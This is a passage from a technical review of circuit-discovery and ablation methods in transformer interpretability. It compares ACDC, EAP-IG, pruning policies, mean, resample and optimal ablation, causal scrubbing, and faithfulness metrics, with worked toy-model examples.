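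Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, and then applied it to seven others. After brief further training on each, it found circuits of 290 to 700 edges with faithfulness between 0.89 and 0.995. Earlier researchers had identified the responsible components for six of the seven, and the policy's circuits contained all or nearly all of those components even before the further training.

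The policy isn't yet a better way to find a circuit. At a faithfulness of 0.9, ACDC's circuits were smaller than the policy's on nine of the ten behaviours where Khadka compared them. For IOI, ACDC kept 211 edges, EAP-IG 1,000 and the policy 1,123, although the policy's circuit was more faithful (0.96, against about 0.9 for the others). The policy also can't recover an edge that EAP-IG filtered out. Khadka left out induction, the continuation of repeated sequences, because a faithful circuit was possible only with about 16,000 candidate edges. The experiment does show that a pruning strategy learned on some behaviours can transfer to others.

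| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per component or edge for each prompt pair, plus the clean and corrupted runs |
| Path patching | Four forward passes per sender and receiver for each prompt pair (the clean and corrupted runs can be reused) |
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge tested; 3,401 to 19,940 per behaviour in Khadka's runs |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, for all edges together |
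| EAP-IG | $m$ forward and backward passes per prompt pair, plus the run on the corrupted prompt |
| Edge Pruning | A forward and backward pass per training example, plus a forward pass on its corrupted version |
| MechRL | About 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, after about 600,000 to train the policy and 40,000 for further training on a new behaviour |

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic use a different method to trace circuits of learned features. They first build a replacement model by swapping the MLPs for a more interpretable network called a cross-layer transcoder. They train the transcoder to approximate the MLPs' outputs using features that are mostly inactive on any given input. They then trace which features influence which others on a single prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph. A follow-up in the Transformer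 Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, added the contributions of individual attention heads to the graph's edges.

The graph describes the replacement model, which can differ substantially from the original. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% for its best transcoder, which appears to mean that the two models' top predictions agreed on 59% of tokens. Goodfire describes this as consistent with Anthropic's results.

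A set of features could therefore be sufficient in the replacement model without corresponding to anything sufficient in the original. To make a claim about the original network, a researcher has to intervene on it and compare the result with its unmodified output. The test also has to specify what happens to the part of each MLP's output that the features fail to reproduce, as with the error nodes of sparse autoencoders. *Circuit-Tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, presents an open-source library that finds feature circuits and runs interventions on them.

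### Attribution scores rank candidates and do not verify them

An attribution score estimates the effect of corrupting one edge while the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. A sufficiency test corrupts everything outside the circuit at once, often more than 95% of the edges. An edge that has little effect in an intact model may have a large effect when most of the model is corrupted.

EAP-IG has the same problem. It averages gradients along a path from the corrupted input to the clean one, but *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that the model leaves this path once the excluded edges carry corrupted values. The resulting errors are hard to control or even quantify. Exact patching also scores edges one at a time, so a circuit built from those scores needs testing too.

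Khadka's results give some idea of how much a ranking can miss. Between 30% and 50% of the edges that the policy kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size built from the top-ranked edges. Deleting these low-ranked edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours.

A candidate's overlap with a known circuit is not enough to validate it. Syed and colleagues compared methods by overlap with hand-found circuits and concluded that EAP was better than ACDC overall. When Bhaskar and colleagues measured KL divergence on IOI, EAP did much worse than ACDC. Conmy and colleagues also used hand-found circuits as a reference, but warn that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones.

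In 2024, Hanna and colleagues tested how circuit overlap relates to faithfulness by running the circuit for one task on another. The two were strongly correlated across all pairs of tasks (0.86 for shared nodes), but mostly because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. Moderate overlap predicted little. The circuit for naming the country of a capital city had a Jaccard index of 0.58 with the circuit for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds". The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. No symmetric measure of overlap could predict both results. Which edges two circuits share also matters, because losing a single edge, such as the one from the input to the first MLP, can make a circuit fail.

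Later work found that low overlap is just as hard to interpret. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 with a penalty for reusing edges from circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Both circuits scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. This is a lenient criterion, and they used zero ablation, so the circuits might not match the full model's logit difference under another ablation. Still, judging one circuit by its overlap with the other would have wrongly suggested that it was a failure.

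Makou and colleagues saw something similar without a penalty when they used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits' edges differed with token frequency, but edges specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

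### Prompts used for tracing must not be reused for testing

A search over tens of thousands of edges can easily pick some that help only on the prompts it used, and the score on those prompts will then be too high. This is especially likely with methods that optimise faithfulness directly, such as ACDC and Edge Pruning.

According to Bhaskar and colleagues, earlier studies scored circuits on the same examples used to find them, although Conmy and colleagues used a held-out set for induction. Bhaskar and colleagues split their IOI data into 200 examples for training, 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also keeps discovery and test prompts separate, and does not change a circuit after the search ends.

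The validation set is for choices made after the search, such as the threshold, the number of edges, or which of several circuits to keep. These choices can inflate a score too. Khadka's policy makes sixteen attempts at each behaviour and keeps the most faithful circuit. If all sixteen circuits have a true faithfulness of 0.90, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score will average about 0.935. Scoring the chosen circuit on new prompts removes this bias. If the researcher changes the circuit after seeing the test score, the next version needs another set of new prompts.

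## Ablating everything outside the circuit

The test itself is short. It takes one forward pass per prompt, plus some runs beforehand to collect the replacement values:

1. Run the full model on a set of reference prompts and store each component's output at each token position. These outputs, or averages of them, are the replacement values. (Zero ablation can skip this step.)
2. Start a forward pass on a clean prompt from the test set.
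3. At each component outside the circuit, overwrite the output with its replacement value before it enters the residual stream.
4. At each component inside the circuit, let the model compute the output as usual. The residual stream now contains the real outputs of earlier circuit components and the replacement values of all the others.
5. Read the logits at the scored position and compute the score. Repeat for every test prompt, and score the full model on the same prompts for comparison.

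Miller and colleagues write the circuit's output on a prompt $x$ as

$$F(x) = M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a})), \quad a \notin C$$

where $M$ is the model, $C$ the circuit, $a$ an activation and $\tilde{a}$ its replacement. The *do* means that the researcher sets the activation instead of letting the model compute it.

Because the circuit's components recompute in step 4, the test covers the whole chain from input to output. If the researcher instead gave the IOI circuit's name mover heads their stored outputs from the full model, the logit difference would probably be close to the full model's even if the rest of the circuit were wrong.

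The reference prompts in step 1 should not overlap with the test prompts. Naganna and colleagues averaged over a large set of arithmetic problems that they kept out of the evaluation, and stored a separate average for each token position. Wang and colleagues also averaged each position separately, and did so within each of the 15 IOI templates. The fifth token may be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, so averaging across templates would blur grammatical information that the ablation is meant to preserve.

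Ablating edges takes more bookkeeping, because the same output has to reach some later components and not others. The researcher can't overwrite it in the residual stream, but can correct the input of each component $v$ separately:

$$\text{input}_v = h + \sum_{u \in U_v} \left(\tilde{z}_u - z_u\right)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream just before $v$, $U_v$ is the set of earlier components whose edge into $v$ lies outside the circuit, $z_u$ is the current output of component $u$, and $\tilde{z}_u$ is its replacement. Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a library that ablates edges efficiently with zeros, means or resampled values.

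### The six choices

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test in terms of six choices. The table lists the choices Wang and colleagues made when they tested the IOI circuit, and those used in the search algorithm ACDC.

| Choice | Options | IOI test | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or branches (whole paths from input to output) | Nodes | Edges |
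| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, resample | Mean | Resample |
| Token positions | All alike, or specific ones | Specific | All alike |
| Direction | Destroy the clean signal, or restore it | Destroy | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | Complement | Complement |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two matched on all six choices. Some of the choices have a right answer, because the test should match how the researcher specified the circuit, but Miller and colleagues think there is often no right answer for the replacement value.

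Direction and set together give four experiments, with different predictions if the circuit is correct:

| Prompt | Values the researcher inserts | Where | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupted | Circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Clean | Circuit | The behaviour appears |
| Clean | Corrupted | Complement | The behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | Clean | Complement | The behaviour stays absent |

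Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run differs from ablating the complement in a clean run, although both seem to give the circuit clean information and everything else corrupted information. In the restoring experiment, the components outside the circuit still recompute their outputs. Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 small on an ABC prompt and inserts the clean outputs of the duplicate token heads. The residual stream now contains the information that "John" is a repeat, and any later head can read it, including heads outside the circuit. If one of those heads passes the information to the output, the behaviour reappears partly through edges that the circuit leaves out. Ablating the complement prevents this because every excluded head outputs its replacement value regardless of its input.

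A second weakness of restoring is that the inserted activations come from a run of the full model, so they already include whatever excluded components contributed upstream. Giving the name movers their stored outputs has the same problem.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for the heads in Pythia-410M that make its preference between two answer words depend on how often two symbols occur in the prompt. Inserting those heads' average outputs from prompts with the opposite counts reproduced most of the shift in preference. They don't conclude that the heads are a sufficient subnetwork, because all the unselected components were still active.

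### A toy model under three ablations

The effect of the replacement value is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. Let a signal $s$ be 1 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones. The model's output is the sum of four components:

- A outputs $2s$.
- B always outputs 1.
- C outputs $-0.5s$.
- D outputs $2s$ if A's output is below 1, and 0 otherwise.

On a clean prompt, the full model outputs $2 + 1 - 0.5 + 0 = 2.5$. D is a backup for A and outputs 0 as long as A works normally. Suppose the candidate circuit is A alone, so the researcher ablates B, C and D. Mean ablation uses averages over an equal mix of clean and corrupted prompts, and resample ablation uses values from a corrupted prompt.

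| Ablation | A | B | C | D | Output | Share of the full model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 100% |
| Zero | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 2.75 | 110% |
| Resample | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 120% |

A does the same thing in every row. The scores differ because of what remains of B and C. Zero ablation removes B's constant, which has nothing to do with the signal, and the circuit appears to fall short. Resampling keeps the constant and removes all of C's opposing contribution, so the circuit overshoots. Mean ablation removes only half of C's contribution. (These percentages simply divide by 2.5. Other ways of normalising them give different numbers.)

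The reference prompts matter as much as the type of ablation. If the averages came only from corrupted prompts, mean ablation would give the same 3 as resampling. If they came only from clean prompts, C would keep its −0.5 and the circuit would score 100%, but so would the empty circuit, because A's average over clean prompts is 2. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over ABC prompts instead of IOI prompts.

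### What each replacement value deletes and keeps

| Replacement value | Deletes | Keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including constant parts of the output | Keeps nothing, but zero may be an abnormal value for later components |
| Noise | Some of the information, depending on the size of the noise | Keeps traces of the original prompt and adds random variation |
| Mean | Whatever varies across the reference prompts | Keeps what those prompts have in common |
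| Resample | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Keeps what they share and adds information about the other prompt |
| Optimal | Everything specific to the prompt | Adds a constant fitted to the task |

Zero is an arbitrary value for most components. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as if it were a fixed bias, like B in the toy model. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

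To ablate with noise, researchers usually add random numbers to the token embeddings and use the resulting activations, which may retain some of the original information. Li and Janson (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024) studied factual recall in GPT-2-XL by altering the embeddings of the subject in sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Adding noise to these embeddings lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%. Replacing them with a constant instead lowered it to 8.7%, which suggests that the noise had left some information about the subject. Larger noise would remove more of this information but push the activations further from those that occurred in training.

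Mean ablation can remove very little information or nearly all of it, depending on the reference prompts. An average over ABC prompts still contains the information that a name should come next, because every ABC prompt ends just before a name. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead averaged over the whole training distribution. They trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights set to zero, then pruned them to find small circuits. Their circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

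In another task from Gao and colleagues, the model has to continue a variable name with either `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the program defined that variable as a set or a string. Both prompts in a matched pair use the same variable name. If a researcher resamples from the other prompt in the pair, the name stays in the replacement values, so the circuit can leave out the part of the model that copies it to the end of the program. An average over all training text removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part. They found that circuits from resampling scored well more easily but were less satisfying as explanations.

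Resampling also adds information, and that can push the answer in a particular direction. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model left it right about 33% of the time, as one would expect from guessing among three sports. With resampled values it was never right, because the corrupted prompt always named a player of a different sport, and the model answered with that sport. The circuit also scored 0%. (The researchers who found it were trying to locate factual recall, not to isolate a complete circuit, so this does not refute their claim.)

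Resampled values can help a circuit by preserving everything the two prompts share, but they can also feed it a wrong answer. Accuracy under resample ablation may therefore not be an upper bound on what the circuit can do alone, as Makou and colleagues claim it is.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether resampling is better than mean ablation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that its output contains no relevant information about the current prompt, not that the model would work equally well if the component always output zero. Substituting the component's output on a random other prompt tests the first claim directly, because that output is normal for the component but has no connection to the right answer.

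The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* adds three objections to zero and mean ablation. The replacement value may lie outside the component's normal output range, it may raise or lower the score unpredictably, and it removes variation that the model may depend on. To illustrate the last objection, the appendix describes a model with three modules, trained with dropout, which randomly sets some outputs to zero. The model normally relies on modules 1 and 2, but when module 2 outputs zero, module 3 takes over. A circuit of modules 1 and 3 would pass a zero-ablation test, although module 3 normally does nothing. With resampling, module 2 would still look active while supplying wrong information, and the circuit would probably fail.

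Gao and colleagues respond that abnormal values matter only if the circuit depends on the components it excludes, and that in those cases they should hurt the score much more often than they help. They also ablated the circuits themselves and confirmed that this destroyed performance. This defence is reasonable for a circuit found by other means, but weaker for theirs, because their pruning method optimised the circuit under mean ablation and could have selected the unusual cases in which abnormal values help. They report that, in early experiments, a test that resampled the excluded nodes' values from training text was much harder to pass. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a later project in the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicates their main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' real computations.

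### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose choosing the replacement value by optimisation. For a component $A$, they use the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where $M_A(X, a)$ is the model's output on prompt $X$ with $A$ set to $a$, and $L$ measures how far this is from the full model's output. The constant is the same for every prompt. To find it, they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

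They argue that a replacement value can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also disrupt later components by giving them signals that match a different prompt, or a combination of signals that never occurred in training, which they call spoofing. If neither of two replacements contains information about the prompt but one does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

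No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, $a^*$. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses of constants, so it can't be lower than the loss of the best one. This result covers zeros, means and values from unrelated prompts. It does not cover values from a matched corrupted prompt, because that prompt shares the clean prompt's template and most of its words.

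The ablation method made a large difference to the loss when Li and Janson ablated single heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling from a random IOI prompt. Resampling from the matched ABC prompt came closest to optimal ablation, which caused 89% as much loss.

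They also searched for IOI circuits under each type of ablation. At 1,000 edges, the KL divergence under optimal ablation was 32% lower than with matched resampling, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with random resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also fared better under optimal ablation. Searches under the other ablations found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower KL divergence than the hand-found one, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing made the hand-found circuit look worse than it was under the earlier methods.

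That seems plausible, but fitted constants can also make a circuit look better than it is. Suppose the toy model's test set contains only clean prompts. The best constants for B, C and D add up to 0.5, so circuit {A} outputs exactly 2.5 and scores 100%. But the empty circuit can also score 100%, using four constants that add up to 2.5. The method is informative only if the right answer varies from prompt to prompt, as the names do in IOI. Even then, the constants can supply anything that all the prompts have in common. The constants also depend on the circuit, so each candidate needs its own fit. The prompts used for fitting should stay out of the test set.

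### The IOI circuit under other ablations

Wang and colleagues got 87% by ablating nodes with ABC means at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time:

| Change | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resampled ABC values instead of means | Systematically lower, though not significantly so for edges |
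| All token positions treated alike | Consistently lower |
| More ABC prompts in each average | Higher |

Some combinations scored above 100%, and others scored below 0%, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name. Miller and colleagues think that Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in the circuit if they had seen such scores, and might have chosen different edges.

Resampling and using more ABC prompts probably affect the result for the same reason. Resampling is mean ablation over a single prompt. When the average covers only a few prompts, it still contains traces of the names in them, which can push the model towards wrong answers. Averaging over more prompts reduces these traces. Wang and colleagues used around seven ABC prompts per template, so their 87% might have been higher with more.

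As with IOI, results for other circuits depend on the ablation method. The Docstring circuit in a small attention-only model did far better in an edge-level test with mean values than with resampled ones. *Circuit Condensation* reports a more extreme case for Docstring circuits in newer models, found by resampling from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B both fell to an accuracy of 0.00, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that stayed accurate when the ablation method changed generally kept most of the graph, which makes sense because fewer edges then carry replacement values.

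Li and colleagues' results on Pythia-410M fit this pattern. They ablated small sets of heads, leaving the rest of the model running, and repeated the experiment with eight kinds of replacement value. Their removal score is 1 if the ablation eliminates the effect of the symbol counts and 0 if it changes nothing. For each ordering of the symbols, the lowest of the eight scores was between 0.52 and 0.81. All of these minimums were below their threshold of 0.85, but even at 0.52, the ablation removed about half of the effect. A sufficiency test replaces far more of the model, so the choice of value can matter more.

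One precaution is to repeat the test with a second replacement value. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the researchers used zero ablation for their main experiments and then reran them with averages over corrupted prompts. If a circuit passes under one value and fails under another, the researcher should work out what information the two values treat differently. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if the decision to output a name is taken as given. (An average over general text would also remove most of the cue that a name comes next, so "mean ablation" here has to refer to an average over similar sentences.)

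### How the ablation changes the correct circuit

Miller and colleagues used models whose mechanism is known exactly to test whether there is a single correct circuit that some ablations are just worse at measuring. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such model, X-Proportion, computes at each position the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter "x". It has two layers with one attention head each, but the program doesn't use the first head or the second MLP. That leaves the input, the first MLP, the second head and the output.

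Whether the edge from the input to the second head belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation method. The head uses this edge only to read the positions of the tokens. Each position has the same encoding in every prompt, so resampling the edge from another prompt changes nothing that the head uses, and the circuit works without the edge. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the circuit fails unless it includes the edge.

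Conmy and colleagues had used X-Proportion and another Tracr model to evaluate ACDC and two other search methods. They counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, as zero ablation requires, but all three methods searched with resampled values or approximations to them. None of the methods fully recovered the circuits defined this way. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits as the edges needed under resampling, and changed the two methods that ablated nodes to ablate edges instead. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

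Likewise, in the toy model, a circuit containing A needs both B and C to output exactly 2.5 under zero ablation, but only C under resampling, because B's replacement value equals its real value. Whether B belongs in the circuit depends on whether producing the constant is part of the behaviour, which the researcher has to decide because it can't be determined by experiment.

### Causal scrubbing

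An ablation test restricts which components can pass on information about the prompt, but not what information they pass on. Causal scrubbing, a method Redwood Research introduced, also resamples activations inside the circuit to test the researcher's explanation of what the components do.

The researcher first writes the explanation as a second, simpler computation graph and matches each of its nodes to a component of the model. Suppose the explanation is that a certain component only checks whether the first number in the prompt is greater than 3. Its output on a prompt that starts with 5 should then be interchangeable with its output on one that starts with 8, whatever the rest of the prompts contain. The algorithm makes every such exchange that the explanation permits, working backwards from the output:

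1. Pick a reference prompt at random.
2. For each input to the output node that matters according to the explanation, pick a random prompt that agrees with the reference prompt on the feature this input is supposed to represent.
3. For all the inputs that shouldn't matter, pick one random prompt and use their values from it.
4. Treat each prompt from step 2 as the new reference prompt for that input, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the components that feed into it, until reaching the model's input.
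5. Compute the output from all these values, score it, and average over many reference prompts.

Wang and colleagues made one exchange of this kind by hand. They believed that the duplicate token and induction heads mainly signal where the repeated name first occurred, so they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions. The resulting drop in logit difference was less than 8% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads.

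Redwood Research applied the full algorithm to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Scores were scaled so that the unmodified model gets 100% and randomly shuffled labels get 0%. An explanation of what three heads compute scored 88% when combined with an account of how two of them get their information, 84% when combined with an account of the third head instead, and 72% with both accounts. More detailed explanations permit more exchanges, so they have more ways to fail. In a two-layer language model, a standard account of induction heads scored only 35%. It scored 86% after the researchers let information flow along several more paths, such as one that lets an induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

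The main obstacle to using this on larger models is the number of paths, because the algorithm has to sample a separate prompt for each path that the explanation distinguishes. The fullest explanation of the parenthesis model already combined up to 51 prompts in one output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them, and can then pass through the MLP or skip it. Across its 12 layers, that makes $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, paths from input to output, even without separating queries, keys and values. An explanation can group most of these together as unimportant, but a detailed one may still have to distinguish many. Miller and colleagues left path-level tests out of their experiments because such tests are often intractable.

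The algorithm also needs prompts that share the right features, and these may not exist. For example, there is probably only one text on the web with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at three other positions.

Few researchers have adopted the method. One of its creators, commenting on the post later, said this was because it is moderately annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field isn't very focused on checking whether explanations are faithful. The creator also called Redwood's own results on IOI "mediocre" and said the group stopped working on interpretability because of the negative results. Another commenter disagreed that there had been so little follow-up and pointed to tests on toy models where the explanations held up well.

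Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right, either. If an explanation leaves out components that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers or C in the toy model, scrubbing removes their effect and the remaining mechanism looks more powerful than it is. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives two examples in which a wrong explanation recovers the full loss because the scrubbed model does better on some inputs and worse on others. This is most likely when the original model has a fairly high loss, since the scrubbed model can then reach a similar loss by making different mistakes.

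## Measuring how much of the behaviour is preserved

An ablation test produces two sets of logits for each prompt, one from the full model and one from the circuit. Researchers can reduce these to a score in several ways, and the same circuit can look nearly perfect on one metric and poor on another.

### Five metrics

| Metric | What the researcher computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference recovered | The circuit's logit difference between the right and wrong answers, as a share of the full model's | Every other token |
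| Probability difference | The probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one | Where the rest of the probability goes |
| KL divergence | How far the circuit's distribution over all tokens lies from the full model's | Which tokens differ, and whether the top answer changes |
| Accuracy | The share of prompts on which the circuit's top answer is right | How strong the preference is, and whether the full model was right on the same prompts |
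| Agreement | The share of prompts on which the circuit's top answer is the full model's | How strong the preference is |

The KL divergence on one prompt is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_t p_M(t) \ln \frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}$$

where $p_M(t)$ and $p_C(t)$ are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to token $t$.

This example uses invented probabilities for one IOI prompt and a three-word vocabulary. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities.

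| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference | Probability difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 3.40 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Circuit 1 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.845 | 3.40 | 0.145 | 0.56 |
| Circuit 2 | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.398 | 5.70 | 0.598 | 0.03 |

Circuit 1 recovers exactly 100% of the logit difference, although it would continue the sentence with "the". Circuit 2 behaves almost exactly like the full model but recovers 168%, because it gives "John" a probability of 0.2% instead of 2%. So the logit difference can miss a large change in behaviour and exaggerate a small one.

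Accuracy and agreement depend on which answers are allowed. Circuit 1's top answer is "Mary" when only the two names are allowed and "the" when all tokens are. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* allows only the two names for IOI, and 14 argument names for the Docstring task.

KL divergence and agreement can also rank two circuits in opposite orders. Suppose the full model assigns two names probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45. A circuit that assigns them 0.46 and 0.49 has a KL divergence of 0.003, but its top name differs from the model's. A circuit that assigns them 0.90 and 0.05 has the same top name as the model, despite a divergence of 0.69. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found many such reversals among real candidate circuits.

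KL divergence and agreement compare the circuit with the model, while accuracy compares it with the right answer, so the first two suit a sufficiency claim better. The logit difference, though, is easier to interpret when the behaviour is a choice between two words. All five metrics come from the same forward passes, so there is little reason to pick only one.

### Normalised faithfulness

In a LessWrong post by Niels and Iván, the authors note that Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness as the absolute difference between the circuit's score and the full model's. For the IOI circuit this is 3.56 − 3.10 = 0.46 logits. Whether 0.46 is small depends on how much of the score would remain with no circuit at all, so most researchers now use the same kind of scale as the arithmetic studies, from 0 for the empty circuit to 1 for the full model:

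$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the chosen metric, averaged over prompts, for the circuit $C$, the full model $M$ and the empty circuit $\varnothing$.

In the toy model from the previous section, the full model outputs 2.5 on a clean prompt, and the candidate circuit is component A alone.

| Ablation | Circuit | Empty circuit | Share of 2.5 | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
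| Zero | 2 | 0 | 80% | 2/2.5 = 0.80 |
| Mean | 2.75 | 1.75 | 110% | 1/0.75 = 1.33 |
| Resample | 3 | 1 | 120% | 2/1.5 = 1.33 |

Normalising makes mean and resample ablation agree. The constant 1 from component B is now in the scores for the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit, so it cancels. Mean ablation removes only half of A's signal and half of C's, but that halves both the numerator and the denominator. Zero ablation still gives a different answer because it removes B's constant from the circuit and the empty circuit but not from the full model, so the constant counts as part of the behaviour. In a real network, mean and resample ablation would agree less closely because components interact, so their effects don't simply add up.

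The same formula works for KL divergence. The full model's divergence from itself is zero, so $F$ becomes one minus the ratio of the circuit's divergence to the empty circuit's. Khadka used this score for the pruning policy. This version can't exceed 1, because any departure from the model's distribution lowers it.

### Scores above 1 and below 0

If the metric is the logit difference, $F$ is above 1 when the circuit's logit difference in favour of the right answer is larger than the full model's. This usually means that the complement contains components that reduce the logit difference, like C in the toy model or the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

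An $F$ of 1.33 is no better than 0.67, because the test is whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and both values are 0.33 away from the full model's score of 1. The higher value would be preferable only if the aim were to build a better model.

A circuit can score exactly 1 and still be missing components. For example, if the toy model also has a component E that outputs 0.5 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, the full model outputs 3. Under resampling, circuit {A} also outputs 3, so $F = 1$. But the circuit leaves out both C and E, whose effects cancel.

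Such cancellation can make a larger circuit score lower than a smaller one. Niels and Iván describe a model in which one node does the task perfectly, another always outputs −1, and a third always outputs +1. Under zero ablation, the first node scores 1 by itself. Adding either of the other two lowers the score to 0, and adding both brings it back to 1.

A negative $F$ means that the circuit does worse than the empty circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores both below 0 and above 1. It compares circuits found on one task with circuits found on an even mixture of two. In GPT-2, the circuit for completing sequences scored −0.47 on IOI. The circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both, and a reader could not tell from these scores that it covers two behaviours whose own circuits fail on each other's task. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,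 a mixed circuit scored 1.25 on one of its tasks and 0.50 on the other.

### Averaging over prompts

Suppose a test has two prompts. The full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. (Take the empty circuit's as 0.) There are two ways to get an average:

$$\text{ratio of means} = \frac{3 + 1}{4 + 0.5} = 89\%, \qquad \text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{0.5}\right) = 137.5\%$$

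The ratio of means suggests that the circuit falls a little short of the full model, while the mean of ratios suggests that it overshoots by a lot. The ratio of means is a weighted average of the two prompts' ratios, 75% and 200%, with weights proportional to the full model's logit difference on each prompt. The mean of ratios weights the prompts equally, so a prompt on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero counts as much as one on which it is large.

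Individual ratios also become hard to interpret when the full model's difference is close to zero or negative. If the full model scores the wrong name higher by 0.5 and the circuit does so by 1, the ratio is 200%, which looks excellent. If the circuit instead scores the right name higher by 1, the ratio is −200%.

Wang and colleagues' 87% is a ratio of means. Miller and colleagues computed both the ratio of means and the mean of ratios for the IOI circuit and found that the mean of ratios was substantially higher. Recent papers, including Arora and colleagues', generally define faithfulness as a ratio of means, which is more stable. But the term "average faithfulness" could refer to either if a paper doesn't define it.

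Neither average shows how much the circuit's performance varies between prompts. In Miller and colleagues' tests of the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. On a few outlier prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's difference was close to zero. They conclude that the circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts. The Docstring circuit's probability for the right answer varied similarly.

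Some of this variation is systematic, because the score depends on which name comes first. The 87% is therefore an average over two kinds of prompt, and it would change if their proportions did. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance across the task, since otherwise it may have been chosen partly because its very high and very low scores balance out. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

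Subtracting the full model's logit difference from the circuit's on each prompt is one way to report the spread without dividing by small numbers. In the two-prompt example, the circuit is off by −1 and +0.5 logits, so its mean absolute error is 0.75. That is a third of the full model's average difference of 2.25, compared with an error of only 11% by the ratio of means.

### Scoring a range of circuit sizes

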